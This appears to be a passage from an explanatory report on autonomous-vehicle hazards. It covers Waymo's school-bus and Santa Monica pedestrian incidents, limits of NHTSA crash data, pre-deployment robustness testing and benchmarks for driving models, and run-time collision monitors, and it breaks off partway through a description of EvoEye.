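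On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but violations can go unnoticed or uncited, and schools close for the summer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman counted "two failed fixes" and pointed out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars in the meantime.

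To a bystander, the January incident would look the same as the ones in September, but it had a different immediate cause. The car running the recalled software moved because of its own calculation about blocking the bus, while the car in January moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. Fixing the first problem would not have prevented the second, so NHTSA needs to establish the causes of the later incidents as well as their number.

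### Hazards that combine, and hazards that spread

On 12 January, the car was unsure whether the bus had its signals on, and the remote worker it consulted was mistaken. Engineers add backup layers like remote assistance because two failures at once should be rare. Suppose a car misjudges one bus in 100 and a remote worker wrongly answers one question in 100. If the errors are independent, both will occur in one encounter in 10,000. But they may not be independent, because a worker who sees only the car's camera images can be misled by the same glare that confused the car.

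Test lists also cannot cover every combination of conditions. A car may handle rain and worn lane markings well separately, yet lose its lane when rain makes worn markings shine. Testing 20 conditions one at a time covers 20 cases, but those conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Other hazards affect many vehicles at once. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but every car in Waymo's recall ran the same faulty school-bus software release. Cars with no fault can also be affected together by a storm or by a power cut like the San Francisco blackout, which puts out traffic lights at many junctions.

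The average number of failures does not show this difference. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1% chance of needing help on any given day and the failures are independent, about 10 cars will need help each day, and the number will rarely exceed 20. If instead all the failures share one cause that occurs on 1% of days, the long-run average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 cars need help whenever that cause occurs. An operator with enough staff to help 20 cars a day would usually have enough in the first case, but would have far too few in the second when the shared cause occurred.

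### When no response is fast enough

Some hazards leave too little time for even a perfect reaction. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour), takes 0.3 seconds to react, and then brakes at 7 m/s². With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*, the distance it needs is

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* = (10 × 0.3) + (100 ÷ 14) ≈ 10.1 metres

If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, the car covers 3 metres before it starts to brake and has 5 metres left in which to stop. It hits the pedestrian at about 5.5 metres a second, or 20 kilometres an hour. A quicker computer would not help much. The system would have to react in less than 0.09 seconds to stop in time, and if the pedestrian appeared within 7.1 metres, the car would hit them even if it reacted instantly.

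Setting the stopping distance to 8 metres and solving for *v* gives a speed of about 8.7 metres a second. Unless the car can steer clear or the pedestrian gets out of the way, the pedestrian is safe only if the car has already slowed to that speed. The car therefore has to slow down before it can detect anyone, based on clues such as a row of parked vans or a school's opening time. In the example, this means driving 13% slower past every place that could hide a pedestrian, including those where nobody steps out.

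On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport.

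Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, which it describes as peer-reviewed, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, that is a large difference for a child. But the comparison covers only the response after the child appeared, and a careful driver might have approached more slowly.

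In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA set out to examine whether the car had used appropriate caution before the collision, given the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA wrote within days of the collision that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters because double-parked cars outside a school and an ordinary queue are different clues to what might happen next.

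Waymo's speeds allow a rough check of how much a slower approach would have mattered. Under constant braking, the distance a car covers is proportional to the fall in the square of its speed. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while braking from 15 mph to a standstill takes 15² = 225. A car doing 15 mph that saw the child at the same distance and reacted as quickly would therefore have stopped just short of her, whatever the braking rate. This calculation suggests that approaching 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision, but it leaves out a lot, including that a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran. It also doesn't settle whether the system should have kept to 15 mph after the lower limit ended.

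### Collisions, ignored signals, stalls and deadlocks

Engineers can also classify hazards by the safety violation they lead to. These violations include collisions, ignored stop signals, stalls, and deadlock, in which several driverless cars on a street each wait for another to move. Origins and violations do not match one to one, since a dirty camera can cause any of these four, and the violation in the school-bus cases had at least two causes.

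Ignoring a signal often harms nobody, so the danger is easy to underrate. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January without hitting anyone. But when a child does step out, a driver who has ignored the signal may be too close to stop.

A driverless car that stalls in traffic removes the danger in its own path but creates one for other vehicles. Suppose it stalls on a motorway ramp just beyond a bend, and a human driver comes around the bend at 30 metres a second. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same braking rate as before, that driver needs about 109 metres to stop. If the stalled car comes into view 80 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 20 metres a second, or 73 kilometres an hour.

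A stopped car can also cause harm without being hit. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects incidents in which stopping was the wrong response. According to testimony at a 2024 hearing, a driverless car blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting. In Austin in 2026, another reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over, as their safety response required, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. They would have passed a test that checked only whether they stopped.

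Vehicles can deadlock when each one yields to the other. A rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described reaching a turn as another robotaxi came from the opposite side, after which "both vehicles just stayed there without moving". Human drivers usually break the deadlock by waving or showing impatience, but two cars with identical software may wait equally long, edge forward together and stop again.

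### What the crash counts record

The main American source on crashes is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The published counts sort crashes by what the car hit and how it was moving, but seldom by the hazard that led to them. In Los Angeles County, Waymo reported 186 crashes in 2026 up to early October, compared with 219 in all of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). A passenger vehicle was involved in 149 of the 186 crashes, a heavy truck in 11 and a first-responder vehicle in two. The Waymo car was stopped in 82 and driving straight in 65. Just over 80% of the 186 caused no apparent injury. Waymo estimates that 43% of its reported collisions across all its cities, excluding those with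 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Those 82 stopped cars do not show that stalling causes crashes, since a car waiting at a red light is also stopped. A comparison with human drivers helps a little. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 crashes reported under the order and compared 828 of them, from 2021 to 2024, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for comparable human-driven vehicles. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, other vehicles hit the automated vehicle about eight times as often as it hit them. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was between about a fifth and a little over half as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones. Crashes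 in which one vehicle turned across another's path were also relatively rare.

These differences are in the mix of crashes and don't measure how often driverless cars crash. Jang also used a language model to code the companies' written descriptions, and the coding seems to reflect the companies' point of view. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded contact areas showed the automated vehicle doing the striking, the model coded only seven that way. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded contact areas. The finding on turns is weaker than the one on single-vehicle crashes, because the federal data provide no direct way to check the coding.

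Even a perfectly coded file would omit much of what this section has described. The order covers only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus or blocks an ambulance without hitting anything does not appear in the file. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the counts alone. The agency added a property-damage threshold for minor crashes in June 2025, which makes totals before and after that date hard to compare. Companies can also ask the agency to withhold the description of the crash and whether the car was inside its ODD, the two entries that would best help a reader identify the hazard.

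The information that remains can mislead. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a third-party copy of the Santa Monica report, gives the car's speed as 6 mph. That was roughly its speed on contact, after it had braked hard from 17 mph. Anyone sorting the file by speed would see a low-speed crash and miss the faster approach, which is part of what investigators are examining.

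## Testing robustness before deployment

Crash reports are written after people have been exposed to a hazard, and the hazard is rarely identified in them. In a test before deployment, engineers choose the hazard, record everything the system does, and can repeat the same drive after every software change. They need to repeat it because new software can break behaviour that used to work, as when a Waymo release led cars to drive past school buses. A saved simulation of a car waiting for a loading bus, run on every new release, might have caught that fault before any child was exposed to it, provided the software processed the simulated bus in the same way as a real one.

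Simulation also lets engineers create rare, dangerous situations without endangering anyone and test competing systems in identical situations, as Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) note in *Fail2Drive*. Engineers mostly use three methods: they corrupt the sensor data, search simulated traffic for situations where the system fails, or inject faults into its parts.

### Corrupting the sensor data

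A corruption test starts with a trained driving system and sensor recordings from an ordinary drive. The tester alters the recordings in a known way, such as by blurring the images or blanking out a camera, usually at several strengths. The system processes both versions, and the tester measures how much worse it performs on the altered one. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark, lists 20 such corruptions, including snow, strong sunlight and motion blur, at five strengths each.

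Some corruptions imitate the physics of bad weather in simplified form. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulate fog, rain and snow by deleting lidar points at random. A point at distance *d* survives with probability e^(−*αd*), where *α* sets the severity. If half the points at 50 metres survive, a quarter survive at 100 metres. They also add false points near the car to imitate reflections from droplets and flakes.

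*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested six end-to-end models on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, with each visual corruption at its highest strength. The table gives collision rates for five of the models, as percentages averaged over plans reaching one, two and three seconds ahead. The last column gives the rates for motion blur combined with a position error of 1 metre and a heading error of 2 degrees.

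| Model | Clean | Noise | Fog | Snow | Brightness | Blur and position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61 | 5.13 | 5.38 | 6.58 | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.30 |
| DistillDrive | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Whether UniAD or CoIRL-AD is more robust depends on the disturbance. UniAD's collision rate more than triples under noise but hardly changes in fog, while CoIRL-AD's rises by about 40% under noise and doubles in fog.

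These collisions are hypothetical. The models planned paths, but the car followed its recorded route regardless, so a bad plan in one frame could not put it in a worse position in the next. A result in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) shows how forgiving this kind of test can be. The paper's model, BridgeAD, had a collision rate of 0.09% with normal images, 0.22% with only the front view, and 1.83% with blank images. On a real street, a car driving blind would soon hit something. The rate probably stays so low because each plan covers only a few seconds and starts from a safe position that the recorded driver had reached.

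Lambertenghi and colleagues used a Volkswagen Passat and 72 corruptions of camera and lidar data to measure how test results differ between recordings and real driving. They first applied the corruptions to a 128-second recording. Next, they replayed recordings on the car's computers to see which corruptions ran fast enough for live use. The limit was 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 milliseconds for a lidar scan, and two detailed snow simulations took more than 20 seconds per scan. Finally, they corrupted the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with bends, parked cars and no lane markings. They began with the strongest version of each corruption and reduced the strength after every failure. An end-to-end steering model used the camera images, and a modular system used the lidar data.

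The recordings were a poor guide to performance on the road. For the camera model, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure rate on the street was 0.56, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. None of the five worst combinations of corruption and strength on the recording were among the five worst on the street. On the recording, one image filter caused an average steering error an eighth as large as synthetic raindrops did. At full strength, the filter led to a collision near the end of the route, while the car completed the route with the raindrops.

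The lidar system was just as hard to predict. Randomly removing points reduced its detections by about a quarter and caused no failure, but a kind of noise that reduced them by less than 4% made the system fail at every strength. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that nearby vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's detections and reappeared during the drives, and suggest that this kept the planner from settling on a path. An average over the whole recording does not show when the system loses a vehicle for a few frames at a critical moment.

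The team then added corrupted images to the camera model's training data, retrained it, and drove both versions three times each on a wet road, with mud on the windscreen, in sun glare and with raindrops. The original model completed one of its 12 runs and the retrained model completed all 12. This is a strong practical argument for corruption testing, although the number of runs is small and the team trained and tested on the same street. The original model had coped with synthetic raindrops at full strength but failed all three runs with real ones. The second route was longer, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a model can pass a simulated weather test and still fail in real weather.

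### Searching for dangerous traffic

A scenario search varies the traffic around the driving system, while corruption tests change only what the system perceives. The tester connects the system to a simulator and chooses a scenario with adjustable settings, such as when another car cuts in and how fast it is going. Testing every combination of settings is rarely possible. For example, five settings with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations, and at 30 seconds a drive, one computer would need about three years to simulate them all.

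Many search programs therefore use a genetic algorithm:

1. The program generates a batch of random scenarios and simulates a drive through each.
2. It scores each drive by how close it came to a violation, for example by the smallest gap between the car and anyone else.
3. It keeps the most dangerous scenarios, mixes their settings and adds random changes.
4. It repeats the process with the new batch until it runs out of time.

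If a car that cuts in misses the test vehicle by 4 metres in one scenario and by 1.5 metres in another, the next batch will contain more variations on the second. The output is the set of scenarios that caused violations, which engineers can replay to look for the cause.

Researchers have refined this procedure in several ways. According to *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), AV-Fuzzer follows the genetic algorithm with a finer search around the riskiest scenarios. The same paper introduces Causal-Fuzzer, which tries to learn how scenes and actions lead to violations and uses this to choose its next changes. Its developers tested it on Apollo 7.0, a modular driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in four kinds of scenario on straight roads and at junctions. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), which also tests Apollo, searches first for conflicts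 between vehicles and then for ways to turn them into collisions. DoppelTest runs several copies of one driving system in the same simulation, which seems a natural way to look for deadlocks between identical robotaxis.

End-to-end systems have similar trouble with hostile traffic. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests UniAD and VAD, another widely used research model, in steady traffic and among vehicles that a program steers into awkward positions. Both models could drive well in steady traffic, but their overall scores dropped markedly in hostile traffic.

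A search program deliberately looks for scenarios that cause violations, so ten collisions in 1,000 searched scenarios do not mean that the car will crash in 1% of situations on the road. Some violations may also be unavoidable, for instance when the program puts a pedestrian too close to the car for braking to help. One way to check is to run the scenario with a driver program that has perfect information. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this for a set of hand-designed scenarios, and their rule-based driver succeeded in 95.3% of drives, so nearly all of the scenarios had a solution.

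Companies may not be ready to use these tools widely. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners called one evolutionary search tool promising, but they could not freely change many of their own scenarios, which were based on logs of recorded drives. When another car only repeats its recorded path, a search program cannot test what would happen if that car braked later.

### Injecting faults

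In fault injection, the tester deliberately breaks something inside the system. The fault might be a dead radar, a wrong number in a message between two programs, or a flipped bit in a processor's memory. For each fault, the tester chooses where it occurs, what value it takes and what triggers it. The tester then runs the same drive with and without the fault to see whether it changed the car's commands, whether it led to an unsafe state, and whether the system detected it. Checking for detection makes fault injection useful for testing resilience as well as robustness.

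In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) studied whether the timing of a fault matters. They tested openpilot, a driver-assistance program that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. They used a hazard analysis to identify the moments when a wrong command would be most dangerous, such as when the car is close to the vehicle ahead and gaining on it. They planned 5,640 simulated runs with faults at those moments and another 5,640 with faults at random times.

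The dangerous condition needed to trigger a guided fault arose in only 3,678 of the guided runs, and 1,316 of those (35.8%) led to an unsafe state, in which the car got too close, stopped for no reason or left its lane. All 5,640 random faults took effect, and 1,634 (29.0%) led to an unsafe state. Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that guided injection covers hazards better. But guided faults caused an unsafe state in only 23.3% of all planned guided runs, a lower rate than for random faults. If a run takes as long whether or not its fault is triggered, random injection found more unsafe states per hour of computing. The methods also differed in more than when faults began, because random faults lasted until the end of the run, while guided faults ended when the dangerous condition passed. Rubaiyat and colleagues call for larger experiments.

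Their findings on alerts are more useful. In 402 of the 1,316 guided runs that became unsafe, openpilot gave no alert. When it did, the average warning time ranged from 2.7 to 6.1 seconds across the five traffic scenarios, longer than the 1.8 seconds an average driver needs to react. If radar or camera data disappeared, openpilot alerted the driver to take control and disengaged without first slowing the car. That design is defensible for driver assistance, but a Level 4 car has no driver to warn. The results for rain, fog and other image faults are less informative about openpilot because its lane-detection software was not public and the researchers had to substitute their own.

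The live tests on the Passat also covered some sensor faults. When Lambertenghi and colleagues reduced the number of lidar beams, the car failed at two of three fault strengths. When they misaligned the lidar data, it failed at all three, even though the system had kept 84% of its detections on average under the same fault on the recording. A badly mounted sensor can still detect most objects but locate them incorrectly.

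Software and hardware faults need tests separate from the sensor tests, because a delayed message or a failing processor can spoil the vehicle's plan even when perception is correct. Rubaiyat and colleagues cite a project that found bugs in 17 autonomous systems by inserting exceptional values into the messages between each system's programs.

### Scoring a whole drive

In closed-loop simulation, the system's own actions change what it meets next, so its errors can build up as they would on a road. A system that has smaller errors than another on recorded data can therefore drive worse in simulation. On recorded data, *Bridging Past and Future* lists an average path error of 0.73 metres for UniAD and 1.70 metres for TCP, a simpler model with one front camera. When each controlled the simulated car, TCP had the higher driving score, 59.90 to UniAD's 45.81, although TCP's training included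 extra guidance from an expert model.

Most closed-loop tests of end-to-end systems use CARLA, an open-source simulator. The CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking, tests each system on long routes, and version 2.0 adds a large set of interactive scenarios. Bench2Drive, also built on CARLA, instead uses 220 short routes, each with one of 44 kinds of interactive scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in. According to *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), Bench2Drive's developers argue that long routes make it hard to tell failures apart. Wang and colleagues tested ARGUS, their protective layer, on both benchmarks.

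The benchmarks rely on three main measures:

- Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car drives.
- Driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each violation.
- Success rate is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in the allowed time without a violation.

Suppose the penalty factor is multiplied by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and by 0.7 for running a red light. A car that does both and completes 80% of its route has a driving score of 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6, and the route does not count as a success.

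The driving score can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose two cars find the road blocked at the halfway point. The first stops and waits, and scores 50 × 1 = 50. The second forces its way through, hitting a parked vehicle, then finishes the route and scores 100 × 0.6 = 60. *Beyond Infraction Scores* points out that when there is no way through, the measure treats a correct stop like a failure. The success rate does not solve this, since it counts both cars as failures.

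The test software can also distort a score. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaced a model's steering with its own, aimed at the next point on the route. When they turned this off on a subset of ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A dummy driver that ignored its sensors and followed the route at a constant 5 metres a second scored 48.57, within five points of both models under the default settings. Ten routes are too few for a precise ranking, but this small gap shows that the benchmark was not measuring much of the models' ability to handle hazards.

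Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still, so models that often got stuck ranked as the most comfortable.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system completes all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a violation. (UniAD's published success rate of 16.36% amounts to 36 routes.) If the true chance of failure on each route is *p* and the routes are independent, the chance of *n* clean routes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would make such a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

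(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 220 routes completed without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.4%. If a fleet met 1,000 comparable situations a day, up to 14 failures a day would still be consistent with that test result. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they may not be. The 220 routes cover 44 kinds of scenario, an average of five routes per kind. In the extreme case where a system always passes or fails all the routes of one kind together, there are only 44 independent trials, and the bound rises to nearly 7%. Repeating a route with small random changes adds even less information than running another route of the same kind. Developers can also invalidate the bound by adjusting the software until it passes. The routes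 then show only that the developers fixed the failures they saw, and estimating how often the system will fail elsewhere requires new routes.

The routes must also resemble the driving that the result will be applied to. Bench2Drive's designers chose difficult scenarios, so even a correct failure rate on its routes is not a failure rate per mile in Austin. To estimate that rate, an operator would have to weight each scenario by how often its cars encounter it there.

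### Hazards missing from the test set

No number of clean trials can put a bound on failures in situations that the trials never include. If a fraction *m* of the situations on the road is missing from the test set, the overall failure rate is

overall rate = (1 − *m*) × rate in tested situations + *m* × rate in missing situations

Suppose *m* is 2% and the car has passed 220 representative tests of everything else. The first term is then at most about 1.3%. The failure rate in the missing situations could be up to 100%, so the total could be as high as about 3.3%. A million more passed tests of the same kinds would reduce the first term almost to zero but would not change the 2%.

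Gerstenecker and colleagues measured how much worse driving models perform in situations missing from their training. They built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator, and the routes in each pair had the same location and traffic. One route used a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changed one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changed routes covered 17 new types of scenario. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the standard routes. TransFuser++ had the highest success rate on the new routes, at 61.1%, down from 78.5% on the standard ones.

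Many standard benchmarks cannot reveal this drop, because they test models on the same scenarios the developers used for training. Some of the failures suggest that the models had memorised features of CARLA's scenarios. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, handled a construction site perfectly but failed completely when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. When they blocked the road with a wall, usually one with a picture of a road on it, the four strongest models went from nearly perfect scores to zero, even though one of them had lidar, which can detect a wall regardless of the picture.

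The experiment also supports the case for testing, because it exposed all of these failures without putting anyone at risk. Developers can now work on them and rerun the same routes. But Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that testing can never cover every rare situation, and they do not claim that results from CARLA carry over directly to real roads.

The four strongest models mostly kept driving normally past irrelevant objects, such as construction equipment beside their lane. They did worst when a new situation required behaviour they had rarely seen, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or staying behind people walking in the lane. In these situations, a combined measure of driving score and success rate fell by an average of 53.6%. The models usually kept following the lane when they should have stopped or waited.

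## Detecting a hazard while driving

A driving model that keeps following its lane when it should stop will not correct itself unless something detects the mistake. A run-time monitor does this by checking, while the vehicle drives, whether a safety violation is approaching. Most monitors compute a risk score for each frame of sensor data and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some base the score on the model's uncertainty or on how unfamiliar its input is. Others check simple physical rules, predict whether the paths of the vehicle and other road users will overlap, or learn from past collisions which internal signals precede a collision.

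### Measuring alarms

Suppose a simulated drive lasts 100 seconds at 20 frames a second and ends in a collision. Engineers label the last three seconds (60 frames) as dangerous and the other 1,940 frames as safe. The monitor raises an alarm on the last 45 frames and on 97 of the safe ones.

- Recall is the share of dangerous frames that set off an alarm: 45 ÷ 60 = 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe frames that set off an alarm: 97 ÷ 1,940 = 5%.
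- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 45 ÷ (45 + 97) = 32%.
- Warning time runs from the alarm to the collision: 45 frames, or 2.25 seconds.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC. This is the chance that a monitor gives a random dangerous frame a higher score than a random safe one, and it is 50% for a monitor that guesses.

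A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. With the reaction time and braking rate from the earlier pedestrian example, a car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 18 metres to stop. An alarm 1.1 seconds before the car would hit a stationary object leaves 15 metres, which is too little, while an alarm 2.8 seconds before leaves 39 metres.

At 20 frames a second, a false positive rate of 5% means one false alarm every second on average. Precision is also far lower on real roads than in tests full of crashes. Suppose a car is on a collision course for three seconds in every 83 hours of driving, so that one frame in 100,000 is dangerous. With the same recall and false positive rate, only about one in 6,700 of the monitor's alarms would be correct. A car that braked at every alarm would hardly move and would often be hit from behind.

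Single-frame alarms therefore can't trigger action directly. The usual remedy is smoothing, such as waiting until three frames in a row set off the alarm. This adds a delay of two frames, or a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres. If the system waited for ten frames, the car would travel more than 6 metres during the delay. If errors in different frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and would occur about once every seven minutes. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next.

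### Uncertainty and novelty

One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several copies of it, called a deep ensemble, from different random starting values. Each copy predicts a steering angle for the same camera image, and the spread of these angles is the risk score. Engineers record the spread during normal drives and set a threshold that normal driving would rarely exceed. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, uses less computation. It trains one network and runs it many times on each image with random parts switched off. Novelty monitors instead check whether the input is unfamiliar. SelfOracle, for example, uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images of normal driving. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data.

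These methods did well in a simple setting. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested them on a network that steers a simulated car around a track at 30 mph. The test set contained 265 failures, some caused by bad weather and some by deliberately defective versions of the network driving in sunshine. An ensemble of five copies caught 94% of the failures on average, with a precision of 78%, and took 2.5 milliseconds per image. SelfOracle, which detects unfamiliar images, did worse on the defective networks because the sunny road was familiar. It caught 95% of the failures in extreme weather but 57% of those caused by defective networks, and that 57% fell to 41% when the alarm had to come three seconds ahead.

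In traffic, the link between unfamiliarity and danger is weaker still, because a van can pull out on an ordinary street. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Monte Carlo dropout to predict collisions by the end-to-end model UniAD, and measured an AUROC of 64% on recorded drives and 50% in simulated emergencies. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested two novelty scores as predictors of bad plans by VAD, another end-to-end model. The scores reached 50% and 53%, so they were almost useless.

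### Simple physical rules

The best-known physical rule is time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travelling at 14 metres a second is 20 metres behind a van travelling at 4, the time to collision is 20 ÷ 10 = 2 seconds, and a monitor with a threshold of 2.5 seconds raises an alarm. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a more elaborate set of rules, defines safe distances and requires a response such as braking when the car violates them. Engineers can also write rules about the order of events in temporal logic. All of these are quick to compute, and a person can check why an alarm went off.

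Each of these rules covers only a particular pattern of conflict. A car in the next lane at the same speed has no finite time to collision, even if it is about to cut in. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested both rules on the modular system Apollo in the CARLA simulator, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5%. On a highway with vehicles cutting in, neither rule detected any of the dangerous frames. At a junction with crossing and turning traffic, time to collision detected 35% of the dangerous frames and RSS detected 2%. Measured per run rather than per frame, time to collision detected all 99 junction collisions, but only 1.1 seconds before impact. Its precision of 75% implies that it also raised an alarm in all 33 runs without a collision.

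*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that run-time safety rules based on distance and speed are also not designed to catch a system that misreads which way to turn or reacts to something imaginary. Some newer driving models describe their intended manoeuvre in words before planning a path, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the path matches the description.

### Projecting motion forward

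A projection monitor takes the car's planned path and a forecast of how other road users will move, draws a box around the car and each road user at every future time step, and raises an alarm if the car's box overlaps another. This handles crossing traffic and cut-ins, as long as the forecast includes them. ARGUS, the protective layer by Wang and colleagues, works this way and uses larger boxes at later time steps to allow for error.

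Xiong and colleagues tested a basic projection monitor on four end-to-end models, using recorded drives from nuScenes. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of where another road user actually went, as 7% to 8% of plans did. When the monitor found an overlap between a plan and the model's own forecasts, it was usually right. But it found one in only 45% to 61% of the collisions and gave the rest a score of zero, the same as for safe driving. To catch 70% of collisions, engineers would have to flag so many zero-score plans that precision would fall to between 11% and 19%. The lack of an alarm from a projection monitor is therefore weak evidence that a plan is safe.

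### Learning to predict collisions

The remaining approach is to train a monitor on examples of the driving system's computations shortly before a collision. Xiong and colleagues built RiskMonitor, which uses the planner's internal numerical summaries of its own plan and of each nearby road user, along with the distances between the road users' forecast paths and the planned path. From these, it estimates the probability that the plan will lead to a collision. It reached an AUROC of 90% to 91% on all four models, compared with 72% to 79% for the overlap rule.

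RiskMonitor was still far from ready to control a taxi. Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive alarms into single events, which is closer to what a passenger would notice. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor caught between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the driving model. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. The test set contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

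RiskMonitor was also tested in a simulator, where it could brake the car. UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs on its own, in 33.3% when the overlap rule could stop the car, and in 23.7% when RiskMonitor could. This is good evidence that an alarm can arrive early enough to help. However, every scenario was an emergency, so the test did not measure how often either method would stop the car needlessly in ordinary driving.

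A learned monitor may not need access to the driving model's internal features. Advani and colleagues trained monitors to predict when VAD's plan would stray more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path. A monitor that used VAD's internal planning features had an AUROC of 87%. Another that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 92%, and adding the internal features did not improve it. Both kinds had an AUROC of only about 70% when predicting whether a plan would pass within a metre of another road user. Similarly, RiskMonitor outperformed a version that used only internal summaries, mostly because it also used the forecast and planned paths. If this holds more widely, engineers could build monitors that keep working when the model's internal design changes.

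A learned monitor's own blind spots are harder to deal with. The monitor may miss dangers that were rare in its training data, and collecting more data at random is a slow way to find such dangers.

### EvoEye: searching for the monitor's mistakes

EvoEye, developed by Cheng and colleagues, looks for situations that its monitor gets wrong. Twenty times a second, the monitor reads four kinds of message from the Apollo driving system: the obstacles that perception has detected, their predicted paths, the car's planned path, and the commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Small neural networks turn each message into a list of numbers, and another network combines the lists into a summary of the frame. A final network uses the summaries of the latest five frames to estimate the risk of a collision in the next three seconds. The idea is that a mismatch between modules can lead to a crash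 even when each module's output looks normal. In the tests, adding the other three modules' messages to those from perception raised the F1 score from 28.3% to 30.1% on the highway and from 62.0% to 67.8% at the junction, so most of the useful information was already in the perception messages.

Training starts with six hours of randomly chosen simulations. The search then works as follows:

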